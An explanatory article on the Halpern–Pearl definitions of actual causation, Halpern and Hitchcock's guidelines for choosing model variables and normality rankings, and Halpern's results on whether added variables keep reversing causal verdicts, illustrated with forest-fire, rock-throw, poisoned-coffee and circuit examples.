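# Halpern and Hitchcock on "Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling"

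## Actual causation and the Halpern–Pearl test

Actual causation is the relation between particular events described by claims such as "this throw broke this bottle" or "faulty brakes caused yesterday's accident." General claims such as "smoking causes cancer" concern kinds of events, and they can be true whatever happens to any one smoker. Scientists mostly want general claims, whereas courts and accident investigators mostly want to know what caused a particular harm. They investigate after the fact, when everyone may agree on what happened and still disagree about which event caused the harm.

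In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2010), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock argued that whether one event caused another depends in part on how a modeler sets up the case. Their essay appeared in a volume honouring Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework they use. Halpern taught at Cornell for nearly 30 years and died on 13 February 2026, according to his obituary from Bangs Funeral Home (2026). Hitchcock holds a chair in philosophy at Caltech.

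### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables, their possible values, and equations for how each variable responds when others are set. Halpern and Hitchcock's running example is a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, ML is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough, the equation is F = max(L, ML). If the fire needs both, it is F = min(L, ML). The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse, so a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike.

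L, ML and F are endogenous variables, which means that the model determines their values and that one can intervene on them. The exogenous variable U, which the model takes as given, represents the weather and the arsonist's motives. It is a pair (i, j) that sets L to i and ML to j. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes, the arsonist drops the match and the forest burns. Most models in this literature are acyclic (no variable influences itself through a loop), and in an acyclic model the context determines the value of every endogenous variable.

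Only endogenous variables can be causes or effects. Oxygen is not a cause of this fire because no endogenous variable represents it. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, remark that someone analysing fires on Mount Everest might well want to include one.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. The notation (M, u) ⊨ [ML ← 0](F = 1) means that in model M and context u, the forest would still burn if an intervention stopped the match from dropping.

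The equations in a causal model describe only what would follow from each possible intervention, so a definition of actual causation can use them without being circular, even though they contain causal information. The equation F = max(L, ML), for example, is true even in a summer without fires, and it does not determine what started any particular fire. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once the modeler has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can in principle check them.

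### Where the but-for test fails

The usual legal test is the but-for test, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. In a model, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if X = x and φ both actually hold, and φ would fail if X were set to some other value x′, written [X ← x′]¬φ. When the fire needs both the lightning and the match, each is a but-for cause of the fire.

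When lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn the forest, removing only one of them doesn't prevent the fire. Only [L ← 0, ML ← 0], which removes both, gives F = 0. By the but-for test, then, neither the lightning nor the arsonist caused the fire.

A harder case is preemption, in which one event produces the effect and thereby stops a backup from producing it. In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test, although hardly anyone doubts that her throw broke the bottle. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for a chain of events, each depending on the one before, but Halpern and Pearl point out that no such chain leads from Suzy's throw to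 the broken bottle.

An obvious repair is to ask whether the effect would depend on the candidate cause if something else had been different. Without the match, the fire would depend on the lightning, so this test correctly counts the lightning as a cause. But it also wrongly counts Billy's throw as a cause, because the shattering would depend on his throw if Suzy had not thrown. A workable definition has to let us suppose that the match was absent but not that Suzy didn't throw.

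### The updated definition

The Halpern–Pearl (HP) definition restricts the alternative situations one may consider. Under the updated definition of 2005, X = x (where X may be one variable or several) is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold.

- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the effect both actually happened.
- **AC2.** The endogenous variables divide into two sets, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are settings x′ of X and w of W such that:
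  - **(a)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. With W set to w, changing X removes the effect.
  - **(b)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values. With X at its actual value, the effect survives even if one makes only some of the changes to W and puts any of the variables in Z back to what they actually were.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this clause, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire.

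Z is roughly the causal process running from the candidate cause X to the effect, and W contains the other variables. The witness is the choice of W, w and x′, which specifies the situation in which the effect depends on X.

When either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the witness for lightning as a cause sets both L and ML to 0. The forest then does not burn, so AC2(a) holds. When L is set back to 1, the forest burns with or without the match, so AC2(b) holds too. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the match is also a cause.

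The 2005 update added the requirement in AC2(b) about *every* subset of W, and a shooting example shows why it is needed. A prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C loads and fires. Under the original 2001 definition, A's loading was a cause of the death, because one could suppose that B had fired and C had not. The updated definition also requires that the prisoner still die if only C's action is changed. He would survive in that case because B did not fire, so A's loading is not a cause.

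### The modified definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, went further and allowed no changes at all to the surrounding variables. One may only freeze them at the values they actually had. AC1 and AC3 stay, and AC2 becomes:

- **AC2(aᵐ).** There is a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w, and a setting x′ of X such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.

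Clause (b) drops out, because setting variables to values they already have disturbs nothing.

One reason to prefer the modified definition comes from an election in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the updated definition, A's 17 voters are causes of the victory and B's two are not. But if a third candidate is on the ballot and gets no votes, B's voters become causes of A's victory as well. This is because the updated definition lets us suppose that eight of A's voters had switched to the third candidate, leaving 9–2–8, and one of B's voters could then force a tie by switching too. The modified definition does not permit that supposition, since the eight did not switch. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) adopts the modified definition partly for a computational reason, which is that checking whether something is a cause is less complex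 under it.

The versions agree on simple cases, since every single-variable but-for cause is a cause under all of them. Elsewhere the modified version is stricter. If the match is held at its actual value of 1, the fire still burns without the lightning, so L = 1 is not a cause by itself. By symmetry, neither is ML = 1. The cause is the pair L = 1 and ML = 1, and its witness has an empty W and sets both variables to 0. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause".

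Whether that is an improvement is a matter of taste, as Halpern more or less concedes. Unlike the updated definition, the modified one distinguishes a fire that needed both sources from one that either source could have started alone. But Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, notes that when two rocks hit a window at once, most people call both throws causes. Halpern answers that what ordinary speakers call a cause often corresponds to a part of a cause in his sense, which makes the disagreement look smaller. He also wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still describes the HP definitions as the most influential account, but notes that a universal definition has been hard to find.

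### The rock throw in two models

Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The simplest model has the equation BS = max(ST, BT), in a context where both throw. This model has the same structure as the forest fire model and gives the same verdicts. Under the updated definition, each throw is a cause. The witness for each sets both ST and BT to 0, with the other throw's variable in W. Under the modified definition, only the pair of throws is a cause, and its witness has an empty W and sets both variables to 0.

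Neither definition distinguishes Suzy's throw (ST) from Billy's (BT), and no definition that uses only this model could, because ST and BT play the same role in it. The model would suit a story in which both rocks hit at the same moment.

Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. The equations become:

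- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

When both throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

Suzy's throw is now a cause under both definitions. The updated definition is satisfied with W = {BT} and BT set to 0. If Suzy does not throw either, nothing hits the bottle and it survives. If she does throw, her rock shatters the bottle, whether or not BT returns to 1 and whichever other variables are set to their actual values. The modified definition is satisfied with W = {BH} and BH held at its actual value of 0. If ST is then set to 0, the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

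Billy's throw is not a cause of the shattering. Under the updated definition, the mirror image of Suzy's witness sets ST to 0, so that the shattering depends on BT. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws even if BH is held at its actual value of 0, and with Suzy not throwing, the bottle stays whole. A witness that sets BS to 0 fails AC2(b) immediately. Any other witness must keep SH at 0, and BH must also be 0, for the bottle to stay whole when Billy doesn't throw. If his throw is then restored while BH is held at 0, nothing hits the bottle, so AC2(b) fails again. Under the modified definition, other variables can be held only at their actual values, and whichever ones are held, Suzy's rock still hits when BT is set to 0. Billy's throw is not even part of a cause under this definition, because Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is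 a cause under the updated one.

The frozen situation is still odd, because Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle with nothing in the way, and his rock does not hit it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defends this kind of freezing by comparing it with studying one causal path among several. If someone's gender affects a loan decision along two paths, one can study either path by fixing the variables that lie off it. Suzy's throw likewise affects the bottle in two ways, by sending a rock into it and by keeping Billy's rock from hitting it. Freezing BH removes the second effect so that the first can be seen.

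One could also suspect that including SH and BH builds the desired answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl consider letting BS record whose rock shattered the bottle, but say that this "borders on cheating". They then offer a version in which no variable names the owner of the successful rock. At each time i, a rock hits if someone throws at that time and the bottle is still whole: Hᵢ = min(Tᵢ, 1 − BSᵢ₋₁). The bottle is broken if it was already broken or a rock hits it now: BSᵢ = max(BSᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ). Suzy throws at time 1 and Billy at time 2. Her throw again counts as a cause of the broken bottle and his does not, which is fairly good evidence that the asymmetry comes from the story rather than from the use of SH and BH. But this model also has variables that the three-variable model lacked.

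### What the model leaves out

In a case of preemption, one can argue that one event rather than its rival was the cause only if the model has a variable whose value depends on which of them caused the outcome. Halpern and Pearl made this point, and Halpern and Hitchcock repeat it almost word for word. In the rock-throwing example, BH is such a variable. In a murder trial with two gunmen, it might be the side on which the bullet entered.

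Hitchcock observes, however, that the three-variable model of the rock throw gets every actual value right and implies only true counterfactuals. It lacks detail, and the choice of which details to include can determine what counts as a cause. Halpern shows this with the forest fire. The original model has F = max(L, ML), with lightning and match both present. He adds one variable, MO, which is 1 if the match alone starts the fire, so that MO = min(ML, 1 − L) and F = max(L, MO). Interventions on L and ML affect the fire exactly as before, but the equations now have the structure of the rock throw, with the lightning in Suzy's place. Under either definition, the lightning is a cause and the arsonist's match is not part of one.

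Nothing in the story put the lightning first. Halpern considers the result a feature because, he argues, a modeler who adds only this variable cares only whether the fire was due to lightning. That fairly describes a defence lawyer, but a prosecutor could add the mirror-image variable, for lightning alone, and rule out the lightning as a cause instead.

Halpern and Pearl had accepted this kind of dependence in 2005. On their account, a causal claim holds only relative to a model. They called this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it shifts the dispute to which model better represents what one wants to capture. They denied that this leaves modelers free to adjust a model until it gives the answer they want, arguing that different models often correspond to different readings of an ambiguous story. But they also wrote that "ultimately, the choice of model is a subjective one", and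 that they had no general theory of how to make it.

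## Halpern and Hitchcock's 2010 essay on choosing variables and defaults

Halpern and Pearl had left the choice of model to the modeler. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes verdicts of actual causation partly subjective, but they think the choice can still be criticized. A lawyer who tells a court that faulty brakes caused an accident has to be able to justify the model behind the claim, and the opposing lawyer has to know which objections to it are legitimate. They can argue about which variables and values to use and what counts as normal, but once the variables are chosen, the world determines the equations.

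The essay illustrates this with a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer might blame the road's design, and an educator might blame the driver's poor training. A sociologist might blame a roadside pub where the driver had been drinking heavily, and a psychologist might blame the end of the driver's relationship. Halpern and Hitchcock call each answer reasonable and say that a suitable choice of variables can accommodate any of them.

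The example is weaker than it looks, because the four answers don't conflict. In a single model with a variable for each factor, all four could count as causes, and leaving out a variable would only remove a candidate. The rock throw is better evidence for the thesis. Both of its models include Billy's throw, but under the updated definition it counts as a cause in only one of them.

### Guidelines for choosing variables

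Halpern and Hitchcock defend their guidelines by showing that a bad choice of variables leads to equations that are wrong, misleading or incomplete about the effects of interventions.

A variable needs enough values to represent the relevant possibilities. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. They obey any superior, but when orders conflict they obey the higher rank. If each officer's variable has only the values "order to march" and "no order", the model can't represent conflicting orders, so it can't represent the rule that the major prevails. Adding a third value, for some other order, allows an equation in which the soldiers march when the major orders a march and the sergeant orders something else, but don't march when the orders are reversed.

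The number of values a variable needs depends on the other variables in the model. If a stuck door opens only under a hard push, the variable only has to record whether the homeowner pushed hard. If any push also sets off a burglar alarm, the variable needs three values: no push, a normal push and a hard push.

Variables must not be logically related to each other. If one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says "hello" loudly, then some interventions make no sense, since she can't say it loudly without saying it. A prosecutor could use this rule to argue against MO, the variable for "the match alone starts the fire", which was used to clear the arsonist in Halpern's version of the forest fire. A match can't start a fire without a fire, so MO is logically related to F. Redescribing MO as "a match falls and no lightning strikes" would make it logically related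 to L and ML instead.

The values of a single variable, however, must be mutually exclusive. Suppose a model of the rock throw has a variable H that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. H cannot represent the case where both rocks hit or the case where neither does. Whatever value H takes, some rock hits the bottle, so no intervention makes the shattering depend on Suzy's throw.

The model must also be able to express the possibilities that matter. An engineer throws a switch, sending a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. If the model has only a variable S for the switch and a variable for the arrival, the train arrives whatever the value of S, so throwing the switch isn't a cause. Adding a variable for whether the train is on the left track and another for whether it is on the right creates a different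 problem, because one train can't be on both. Halpern and Hitchcock recommend the variables LB and RB, which are 1 if something blocks the left or the right track, respectively. Throwing the switch then counts as a cause of the arrival under the updated definition, because with RB set to 1, the train arrives only if the engineer throws the switch. Under the modified definition, throwing the switch is part of a cause, and the other part is that the right track is clear.

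Many people will find that verdict odd, since the right-hand track was in fact clear. A model that follows the guidelines can therefore still give an answer that few would accept. Halpern and Hitchcock say that taking normality into account can rule out this answer.

Events at different times need separate variables. A careless camper will go camping in early June unless the forest burns in May, and if he goes, his campfire will burn it down. With a single variable F for a fire at any time, the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. Giving F three values (no fire, May fire, June fire) is not much better, because the equations then imply that starting a fire in June would send him camping at the beginning of June. The model that works has F1 for a fire in May and F2 for a fire in June:

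- C = 1 − F1
- F2 = C × (1 − F1)

Now only an intervention on the forest in May affects his plans. In a footnote, Halpern and Hitchcock admit that their own model of the rock throw breaks this rule, because it has one undated variable for the bottle. The version with dated variables gives the same verdict.

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the guidelines to set aside some metaphysical disputes. Philosophers have argued over whether a push and a hard push are one event or two, and whether a fire delayed by rain is the same fire that would have burned earlier. Halpern and Hitchcock call the first question a pseudoproblem. In both cases, they would ask which variables describe the effects of interventions without misleading anyone.

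The guidelines are good for identifying defective models but less helpful for choosing between two sound ones. The three-variable model of the rock throw has no logically related variables and no loops, but it leaves out whose rock arrived first. Calling this a fault assumes that the order of arrival matters, which may be what the two sides in a court case disagree about.

### Adding a ranking of what is normal

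Even a well-chosen set of variables may not be enough. In an example that Hitchcock adapted from the philosopher Eric Hiddleston, an assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say that the antidote didn't cause the victim's survival.

Let A be 1 if the assassin does *not* add poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. Then VS = max(A, B), and all three variables are 1. The forest fire example has the same equation and values, with the match in place of the antidote, so any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the two examples alike. The antidote is a cause under the updated definition and part of a cause under the modified definition.

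Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add a normality ordering, using a method Halpern published in 2008. A world is a complete assignment of values to the variables. A function κ gives each world a rank, either a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity, with higher ranks for less normal worlds. The statement "if p, then typically q" is true if q holds in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p holds. Their only change to the definition of a cause is an added requirement in AC2(a) that the witness be true in some world s with κ(s) ≤ κ(s\*), where s\* is the actual world. This limits the alternatives considered to those at least as normal as what happened.

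The idea has support from psychology and law. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed that when people imagine how an event could have been avoided, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine. If a man leaves work at his usual time and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic, we blame the traffic, although leaving ten minutes earlier would also have got him home on time. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that "the oxygen caused the fire" makes sense only if the oxygen was somehow abnormal.

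For the coffee, the essay offers these ranks:

| World | Does the victim survive? | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither poison nor antidote | Yes | 0 |
| Antidote only (what happened) | Yes | 1 |
| Poison only (the witness) | No | 1 |
| Both | Yes | 2 |

With the printed numbers, the antidote is still a cause, although Halpern and Hitchcock say that this ranking stops it from being one because the world with poison is less normal than the actual one. The witness is the world with poison and no antidote, the only one in which the victim dies. That world and the actual world both have rank 1, and the test allows ties.

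Giving the poison-only world a rank of 2 produces the verdict they want. It also stops the assassin's restraint from counting as a cause of the survival, since that claim relies on the same witness. Requiring the witness to be strictly more normal would work here too, but it would be a bad general rule because nothing would count as a cause if all worlds had the same rank.

The slip is easy to repair, but changing a single number in the ranking from 1 to 2 reverses the verdict, even though every equation stays the same. The new number also needs a justification, because putting poison in coffee is morally worse than putting in an antidote but isn't obviously rarer. One could also say that assassins typically poison people, which would make the witness fairly normal and the antidote a cause after all.

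A second example concerns omissions. Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors, and doctor 1, who is responsible for him, forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so by the equations alone each one's failure to do so is also a cause of his still being sick the next day. Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 1 to worlds where the responsible doctor treats him, rank 2 to worlds where nobody does, and rank 3 to worlds where some other doctor does. The actual world has rank 2, so the test for causation can consider a world where doctor 1 treats Billy, but not one where another doctor does.

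This result also depends on an unstated choice to make the assignment of doctors exogenous. If the assignments were endogenous, one could suppose that doctor 2 had been responsible for Billy and had treated him. That world has rank 1, and doctor 2's failure to treat Billy would become a cause.

### Where the norms come from

Halpern and Hitchcock worry that the ranking gives modelers too much freedom. A modeler can defeat any claim of causation by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness for that claim. A ranking can exclude witnesses but can't create them, so this freedom is more useful to someone denying that an act caused a harm than to someone asserting it.

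Their answer is that norms aren't arbitrary, and they list four kinds that affect people's causal judgments.

- **Statistical norms** concern what happens most often. Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a Mr. Jones who was in an accident on his way home. His usual departure time was 5:30, and whether he had left then or earlier affected which alternatives people considered.
- **Moral norms** concern what people ought to do. In work by Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, people with different views on abortion differed over how abnormal it was to take insufficient care of a fetus, and this could lead them to different judgments about what caused a miscarriage.
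- **Institutional policies** can be norms too. Knobe and Ben Fraser described a department that let administrative assistants take pens but not professors. People were more likely to call the professor's taking a pen a cause, even when the two acts were otherwise similar.
- **Norms of proper functioning** apply to organs and machine parts, such as hearts and spark plugs.

The law supplies further norms. If a seat belt that falls below the legal standard breaks, a court could judge it a cause of a death, but if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force, the court would blame the circumstances of the crash.

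This is reasonable evidence about how people judge causes, but it doesn't show which norm should take precedence when two conflict, as they may over the poisoned coffee. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, explicitly leave that question to others. They treat the flexibility as an advantage, because people who agree on all the equations can still disagree about causes if they have different norms in mind. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a neighbour who didn't water some flowers caused them to die. The framework can represent either opinion and show where they differ, but it can't settle the disagreement.

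### Must a verdict depend on the model?

Some philosophers want to remove the dependence on a model. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2018) proposes a requirement called Model Invariance: if two correct models both contain C and E, then C caused E in both or in neither. Gallow also holds that a correct model stays correct when an inessential variable is removed. A variable for oxygen is inessential when oxygen is present anyway, and so is a simple link in a chain, such as the current between a switch and a bulb.

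The HP definitions don't meet this requirement, as one of Gallow's examples shows. Neurons A and C both fire. C makes D fire, which makes E fire. A would have made E fire through B, but C stops B from firing. The equations are D = C, B = min(A, 1 − C) and E = max(B, D). This is preemption, with C in Suzy's role. C counts as a cause of E's firing because E depends on C when one holds B at its actual value of 0.

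If we take A's firing for granted, then B = 1 − C. B is now a simple link between C and E, and removing it leaves D = C and E = max(1 − C, D). In this model, setting C to 0 makes E fire whatever value D is set to, so no witness remains and C is no longer a cause.

Gallow's theory avoids such reversals, partly because it has a stricter standard for correct models. On this standard, a model with only the variables A, C and E, where E = max(A, C), is incorrect because it implies that A and C affect E along separate paths. The three-variable model of the rock throw has the same form, and Hitchcock regards that model as accurate but lacking detail. So part of the dispute is whether leaving something out can make a model false.

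In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther treat the 2021 version of Gallow's theory as the strongest competitor to their own. But Gallow's theory also relies on a distinction between default and deviant values, and Gallow says that any theory that does so is incomplete until someone explains independently which values are which. Even if the theory frees verdicts from the choice of inessential variables, they could still depend on judgments about what is normal.

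The philosopher Jenn McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that many philosophers say C caused E if C counts as a cause in at least one apt model, meaning one that represents the situation appropriately. Others require C to count as a cause in every apt model. Halpern and his co-authors instead try to justify the particular model they use.

Under the updated definition, neither rule gets both standard examples right unless one first excludes some models. If causation in one model is enough, Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering, because it is a cause in the three-variable model. Requiring causation in every model fixes that but fails for the forest fire. Adding one variable gives a model in which the arsonist is not a cause, and adding its counterpart gives a model in which the lightning is not a cause, so nothing counts as a cause of the fire. The results therefore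 depend on which models are apt, the question the 2010 guidelines were meant to help with.

McDonald also argues that aptness is relative to which possibilities we allow. For example, one rule is that different variables must be independent. If there is only one train, whether the left track is occupied and whether the right track is occupied aren't independent. But McDonald points out in part 2 of *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that there could have been a second train, and if we allow for that, the two variables satisfy the rule.

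McDonald's *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* gives another example. A pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things lives beside a factory whose paint chips are all scarlet or cyan. It sees a scarlet chip and pecks. The pigeon would peck at any red chip if we hold fixed what the factory makes, because every red chip there is scarlet, but not if the chip could have been any colour. A model with the variable "red or not" is therefore accurate given one set of background possibilities and inaccurate given another. If one apt model is enough for causation, the chip's being red caused the peck without qualification, which seems too general.

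McDonald gives two reasons why including every possibility in one complete model would not avoid this. First, some systems change their structure. When a piston is locked, the volume of the gas beneath it helps determine the pressure, but when the piston moves freely, the pressure helps determine the volume. No single set of equations of this kind covers both cases. Second, if every physical possibility counts, almost anything causes almost anything that happens later. A car parked near Seattle in 1932 could, in principle, have travelled through a wormhole and stopped the COVID-19 pandemic from starting, so its being parked would be a direct cause of the pandemic.

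McDonald concludes that causation involves a cause, an effect and a set of background possibilities. There is no single correct set, but once one is fixed, what caused what is not up to us. On this relativist view, norms affect only which of many real causal relations we care about. McDonald places Halpern and Hitchcock among those who have given up realism about actual causation, the view that facts about what caused what are independent of our minds and language.

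That is a real difference in metaphysics, but it would change little for the lawyer with the faulty brakes, because someone still has to choose the background possibilities and defend the choice.

### Does the verdict settle down?

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest defending or attacking a model by checking whether its causal claims hold up as one adds variables. In an endless sequence of models M¹, M², M³ and so on, each extending the last by one variable, the claim that X₀ = 1 caused Y = 1 might be true in the first, false in the second, true in the third, and keep alternating. A lawyer could then fairly object to an opponent who relied on, say, M⁷. But if the claim's truth value never changed after some model Mᵏ, that would be a strong reason to accept Mᵏ as detailed enough.

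Halpern and Hitchcock guessed that extra variables change a verdict only when they change the pattern of paths of influence. In the forest fire, one path leads from the lightning to the fire and another from the match, and adding a small brush fire along one of them still leaves two paths. In the rock throw, adding SH and BH creates a third path, from Suzy's throw through her rock's hit to Billy's miss and on to the bottle. They offered this idea as an intuition, without a proof, and wrote that nobody had yet worked out the exact conditions under which verdicts remain stable.

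## Halpern's 2016 paper on whether added detail keeps reversing the verdict

Halpern took up this question in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (*Review of Symbolic Logic*, 2016). He proved that adding variables can keep reversing a verdict endlessly, but that this cannot happen if departures from the new variables' equations count as abnormal. The question mattered to him because the same paper defends the HP definition against several counterexamples, mostly by adding variables. His results apply to the updated HP definition.

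### One equation, two stories

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn sent Halpern one of the counterexamples by email. A switch S connects a bulb C to power source A when S = 0 and to power source B when S = 1. The equation is C = (¬S ∧ A) ∨ (S ∧ B), where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". When A, B and S are all 1, the bulb is on because of B, and A looks irrelevant because the switch has disconnected it.

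The updated definition still counts A = 1 as a cause. The witness sets S and A to 0, which turns the bulb off. Setting A back to 1 turns it on, and it stays on if S also goes back to 1, because B then lights it.

Halpern replies that the same equation also describes a different device, in which B is the switch. When B is 1, the bulb lights if either A or S is on. When B is 0, it lights only if A is on and S is off. The equation for this device is C = (B ∧ (A ∨ S)) ∨ (¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S), which agrees with Spohn's formula for all eight settings of A, B and S. Here A and S would each have been enough to light the bulb, and it seems reasonable to call A = 1 a cause. As with the coffee and the forest fire, a definition that uses only the equation and the actual values has to treat the two devices alike.

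Halpern therefore adds a variable for each route to the bulb. For Spohn's device, these are D = ¬S ∧ A and E = S ∧ B, with C = D ∨ E. The actual values are D = 0 and E = 1. A can affect the bulb only through D, so any witness for A must have E at 0, or the bulb would stay on. But AC2(b) requires the bulb to light when A is restored, even if D is held at its actual value of 0. With D and E both 0, the bulb stays off, so A = 1 is no longer a cause, while B = 1 and S = 1 still are. For the other device, Halpern adds variables for B ∧ (A ∨ S) and ¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S, and A = 1 remains a cause.

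He treats the philosopher Brad Weslake's lamp example in the same way. Three switches each have three positions, and the lamp is on if at least two switches match or, equivalently, if at least one position is unoccupied. Suppose one switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The switch at 1 seems irrelevant on the "matching" description but not on the "unoccupied" one. Adding variables for matching pairs removes it as a cause, but it remains a cause if the added variables represent unoccupied positions.

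A real circuit need not have any component corresponding to D. Halpern calls D and E "structuring" variables, which help a modeler organize the story. A modeler who adds D must be able to intervene on it, so Halpern insists that D is not just shorthand for "A is on and S is off". Setting D to 0 while A is on and S is off might represent a faulty connection. The possibility of such an intervention also answers the objection that D breaks one of the 2010 guidelines by being logically related to A and S.

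The defence shows that these counterexamples are underdescribed, but it also makes the HP definition hard to test. A defender can respond to any unwelcome verdict by looking for a missing variable, and in these examples intuitions about the verdict guide the search. Halpern proves that extra variables could have replaced the 2005 update. Whenever a single-variable cause under the 2001 definition is not a cause under the updated one, one can add variables until it is not a cause under the 2001 definition either. For the prisoner and the two guns, a variable for "B fires a loaded gun" is enough. But the variables from the general proof can be unnatural, and Halpern notes that software that searches for causes would need a principled way to choose them.

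### Hall's objection and the case against normality

Ned Hall, who devised the standard version of the rock throw, attacked verdicts that come from odd variables. In Halpern's simplified version of his example, there are two separate chains, B = A and E = D, and all four variables are 1. Clearly D = 1 doesn't cause B = 1. The example then replaces A with a variable X that is 1 if the context makes A and D agree. A can be recovered from X and D, so the equation for B becomes "B = 1 if X and D are equal". With X at 1, changing D to 0 changes B to 0, so D = 1 is now a cause of B = 1. Hall called this "plainly silly" and thought it looked no better if one added that causal claims are relative to a model.

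Halpern answers with two stories about an opinion poll. In one, Alice asks Betty which party she prefers, David asks Edward, and Alice and David both report "Democrat". David's report has no effect on what the pollsters record for Betty. In the other, nobody talks to Betty. Xavier learns from Carol only that Betty and Edward share a preference, and the pollsters combine this with David's report to infer that Betty is a Democrat. Here David's report is a cause of Betty's recorded preference, and the model with X describes the case correctly.

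This reply is stronger than the one to Spohn. If Alice has talked to Betty, the model with X is wrong, because it implies that a different report from David would have changed Betty's record. One can reject it on the 2010 essay's principle that the world determines the equations, without relying on intuitions about causes.

Adding variables can also make the normality ordering unnecessary in some cases. In the coffee example, Halpern adds a variable PN for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. No poison was neutralized, so the actual value of PN is 0, and the bodyguard's antidote no longer counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even without a ranking of worlds. In an unpublished 2013 manuscript, the philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer used this case and others to argue that a theory of causation doesn't need normality.

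Halpern disagrees, because people do seem to use normality when they judge causes, it allows some causes to be better than others, and he has no theorem guaranteeing that extra variables can always replace it. He also cites Jonathan Livengood's example, in which Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district and neither votes. Jack normally votes Republican and Jill normally votes Democrat. In the simplest model, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, but if voting Democrat is abnormal only for Jack, then only Jill's abstention is a cause. The example is not very convincing, because the witness for Jill also requires many Republicans to switch sides, which is abnormal in that district.

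### How a verdict can alternate forever

Halpern considers only conservative extensions, because adding a variable that changes the story could easily reverse a verdict. For instance, giving Billy's throw a second way to break the bottle would make it a cause. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if it has the same exogenous variables, keeps all of M's endogenous variables, and gives each of these old variables the same value as M does in every context, however one sets the other old variables. It follows that M and M′ agree on every counterfactual that involves only old variables. Halpern compares extending a model this way to looking at the same scene through a better magnifying glass.

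Even so, a verdict can keep reversing indefinitely. Halpern starts with a model M₀ in which A and B are both 1 and neither affects the other, so A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1. He then adds one variable at a time.

| Model | New variable | B is 0 if | Is A = 1 a cause of B = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | never, in this context | No |
| M₁ | X₁, actually 1 | A = 0 and X₁ = 0 | Yes |
| M₂ | Y₁ = X₁ | A = 0 and X₁ = Y₁ = 0, or A = 1 and X₁ ≠ Y₁ | No |
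| M₃ | X₂, actually 1 | either condition for M₂ holds, or A = 0 and X₂ = 0 | Yes |

In M₁, interventions on A alone still make no difference to B, because X₁ stays at 1. The extension is therefore conservative. But X₁ = 0 is now a witness. With X₁ at 0, B equals A, and when A is 1, B stays at 1 if X₁ goes back to 1.

M₂ is conservative too, because Y₁ equals X₁ unless someone intervenes on Y₁. A witness for A = 1 would still have to set X₁ to 0, and Y₁ would also be 0, either because it follows X₁ or because the witness sets it. AC2(b) then lets us restore A to 1 and put just one of X₁ and Y₁ back to 1. X₁ and Y₁ now differ, so B is 0 and the witness fails. M₃ adds a new variable X₂ that does what X₁ did in M₁. Adding Y₂ would undo that, and so on.

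Under the modified definition, A = 1 is never a cause by itself in this sequence, but it alternates between being part of a cause and not.

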